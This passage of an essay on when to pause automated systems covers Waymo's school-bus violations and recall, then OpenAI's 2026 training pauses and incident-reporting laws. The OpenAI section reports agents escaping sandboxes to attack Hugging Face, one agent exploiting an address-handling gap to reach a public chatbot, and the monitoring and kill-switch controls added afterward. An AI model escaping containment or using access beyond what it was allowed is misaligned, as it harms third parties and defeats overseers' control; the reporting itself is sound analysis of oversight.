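The district asked Waymo to stop driving on school-day mornings and afternoons. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. The company refused to suspend service and said its update already made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update.

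NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on while its signals were still on. It also mentions features that Waymo designed to avoid impeding priority vehicles. If these features contributed to the fault, a measure against excessive caution, one of Waymo's release criteria, weakened a safety rule.

Rolling back Waymo's software might not have stopped the violations. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covers software released on or after 20 August 2025. But *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May, so earlier versions may have had the problem too.

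The violations continued, and Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Allowing for holidays, there had been roughly one violation per school week since the letter, which is not clearly an improvement on 1.5 per week.

One of the new cases had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. It asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus. Correcting the driving software alone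 would not have prevented the assistant's mistake.

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The report will recommend safety changes, but the board cannot order a company to make them.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, which is that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency kept the total number of incidents confidential and has not found that the fix failed.

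Most incidents could have come after the fix even if it helped, because the period after it was much longer. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the 13 weeks between the August release and the fix, then 21 in the following 50 weeks, the weekly rate would have fallen by 73 percent. The Austin counts are stronger evidence that the first update was inadequate, since they show violations continuing at close to the old rate.

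Waymo says it has improved its cars further and has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Citations miss some violations, but that period includes about two dozen school weeks, and such a long gap would be surprising if the cars were still passing buses at the old rate and police were still issuing tickets. The later changes may have worked, although the first did not, but NHTSA has not yet decided.

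### OpenAI's two pauses, 2026

OpenAI's pauses stopped training and testing rather than a public service. On 20 July 2026, the company discovered that AI agents it was testing had left their sandbox and were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents had found a way out and hundreds had joined the attack.

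On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks to strengthen its research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* notes that Kahn dates the start to late July, though OpenAI did not answer when Reuters asked. On 7 August OpenAI had also stopped any work on its unreleased Astra models that did not meet new security requirements. The largest planned training run remained on hold.

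Under the August changes, staff were to pause an activity when monitoring flagged it as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also acknowledged that the tighter security had delayed research.

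A month later, staff were too slow to act on an alert. On 20 September, an agent was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only stored web pages. When its searches failed, it found a gap in how the sandbox handled internet addresses and used it to query a public chatbot. The monitoring system detected this, and a reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run did not stop automatically, which left staff unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

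OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would restart only after confirming that the gap was closed and attacking its own defences to look for other gaps. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reports that the company also decided never to resume training the model involved, although the reward had correctly penalised the behaviour.

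Teams of AI agents tested the defences and found unknown software flaws that let them escape sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The tests therefore uncovered faults beyond the one that had caused the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found other weaknesses in a separate review and said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

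In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can halt any research job. Before a model generates output, the software running it checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once Control Room receives an order to stop a job, the model can continue for at most 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every request is denied, so research stops instead of continuing unprotected. Raj (2026) adds in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every job involving agents must now have an approved safety case.

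The 35 seconds begin only when someone or something gives the order to stop. In September, much of the delay came before the order, so Control Room will help less if staff are again unsure whether to stop.

Models now also need a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company acknowledges that the requirements slow its releases. But it still decides itself when to stop and restart, whereas Cruise needed the DMV's permission to return.

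### Who has to be told, and how soon

| Duty | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crash-reporting order | Crashes involving automated driving | Five days for the serious ones |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" at developers of the most capable AI models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents at large developers of such models | 72 hours |

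The federal order worked as intended when a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the regulator that day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA. But the order covers only crashes, so it requires no report when a car passes a school bus without hitting anything. A manufacturer must separately report a safety defect within five working days, but only after it has determined that one exists. The pattern of cars passing school buses therefore came to light through television footage and bus cameras.

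SB 53 has a similar gap. It counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that quietly reaches a chatbot through a hole in a sandbox may fit neither description. New York's shorter deadline would not help if the developer concludes the event doesn't count.

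OpenAI has promised to disclose more than such laws require. In September, it said it would publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* explains. Complex cases can take longer. The promise followed criticism that the company had acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

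A deadline also doesn't ensure that a report is complete. Cruise filed federal reports within days of its crash but left out the dragging.

### Should a system that is safer than people keep running?

Waymo's record is a strong argument for keeping a service running after a violation. Its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers do. They drive two million miles a week, so replacing them with average human drivers over the same distance would add about six injury crashes a week. The actual increase would probably be smaller, because some passengers would walk or take a train. But the known school-bus violations injured no one, so suspending the whole service over them would probably have hurt more people than it protected.

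Human drivers also break this rule, as the five other vehicles on East Oltorf Street show. The relevant comparison is how often each kind of driver passes a bus per encounter. Waymo said its cars did better, but outsiders can't check this without the number of violations and encounters.

The opposing argument is that repeated violations of a plain rule justify stopping the deployment, whatever the average shows. It doesn't take hundreds of millions of miles of driving to establish that a car passed a school bus's stop arm. The violations are also less independent than those of human drivers, since every car runs the same software and can repeat the same mistake. The children at the bus stop bear the risk, while the benefits of fewer crashes go mostly to other people.

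This argument is strongest after a promised fix has failed, because the failure shows that the operator doesn't fully understand the fault. But it supports stopping only the activity that breaks the rule. Banning driving for two hours each morning and two each afternoon on 180 school days would remove 8 percent of the year's hours, though a larger share of trips because demand is high then. Waymo accepted similar restrictions for construction zones and floods. It should have accepted one in Austin by January 2026, when violations were continuing after the recall, and lifted it once camera footage showed that the cars were stopping.

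Neither argument applies well to Cruise. A favourable average can justify keeping a service running only if regulators trust the company's account of its crashes, and by late October 2023 the DMV did not trust Cruise's.
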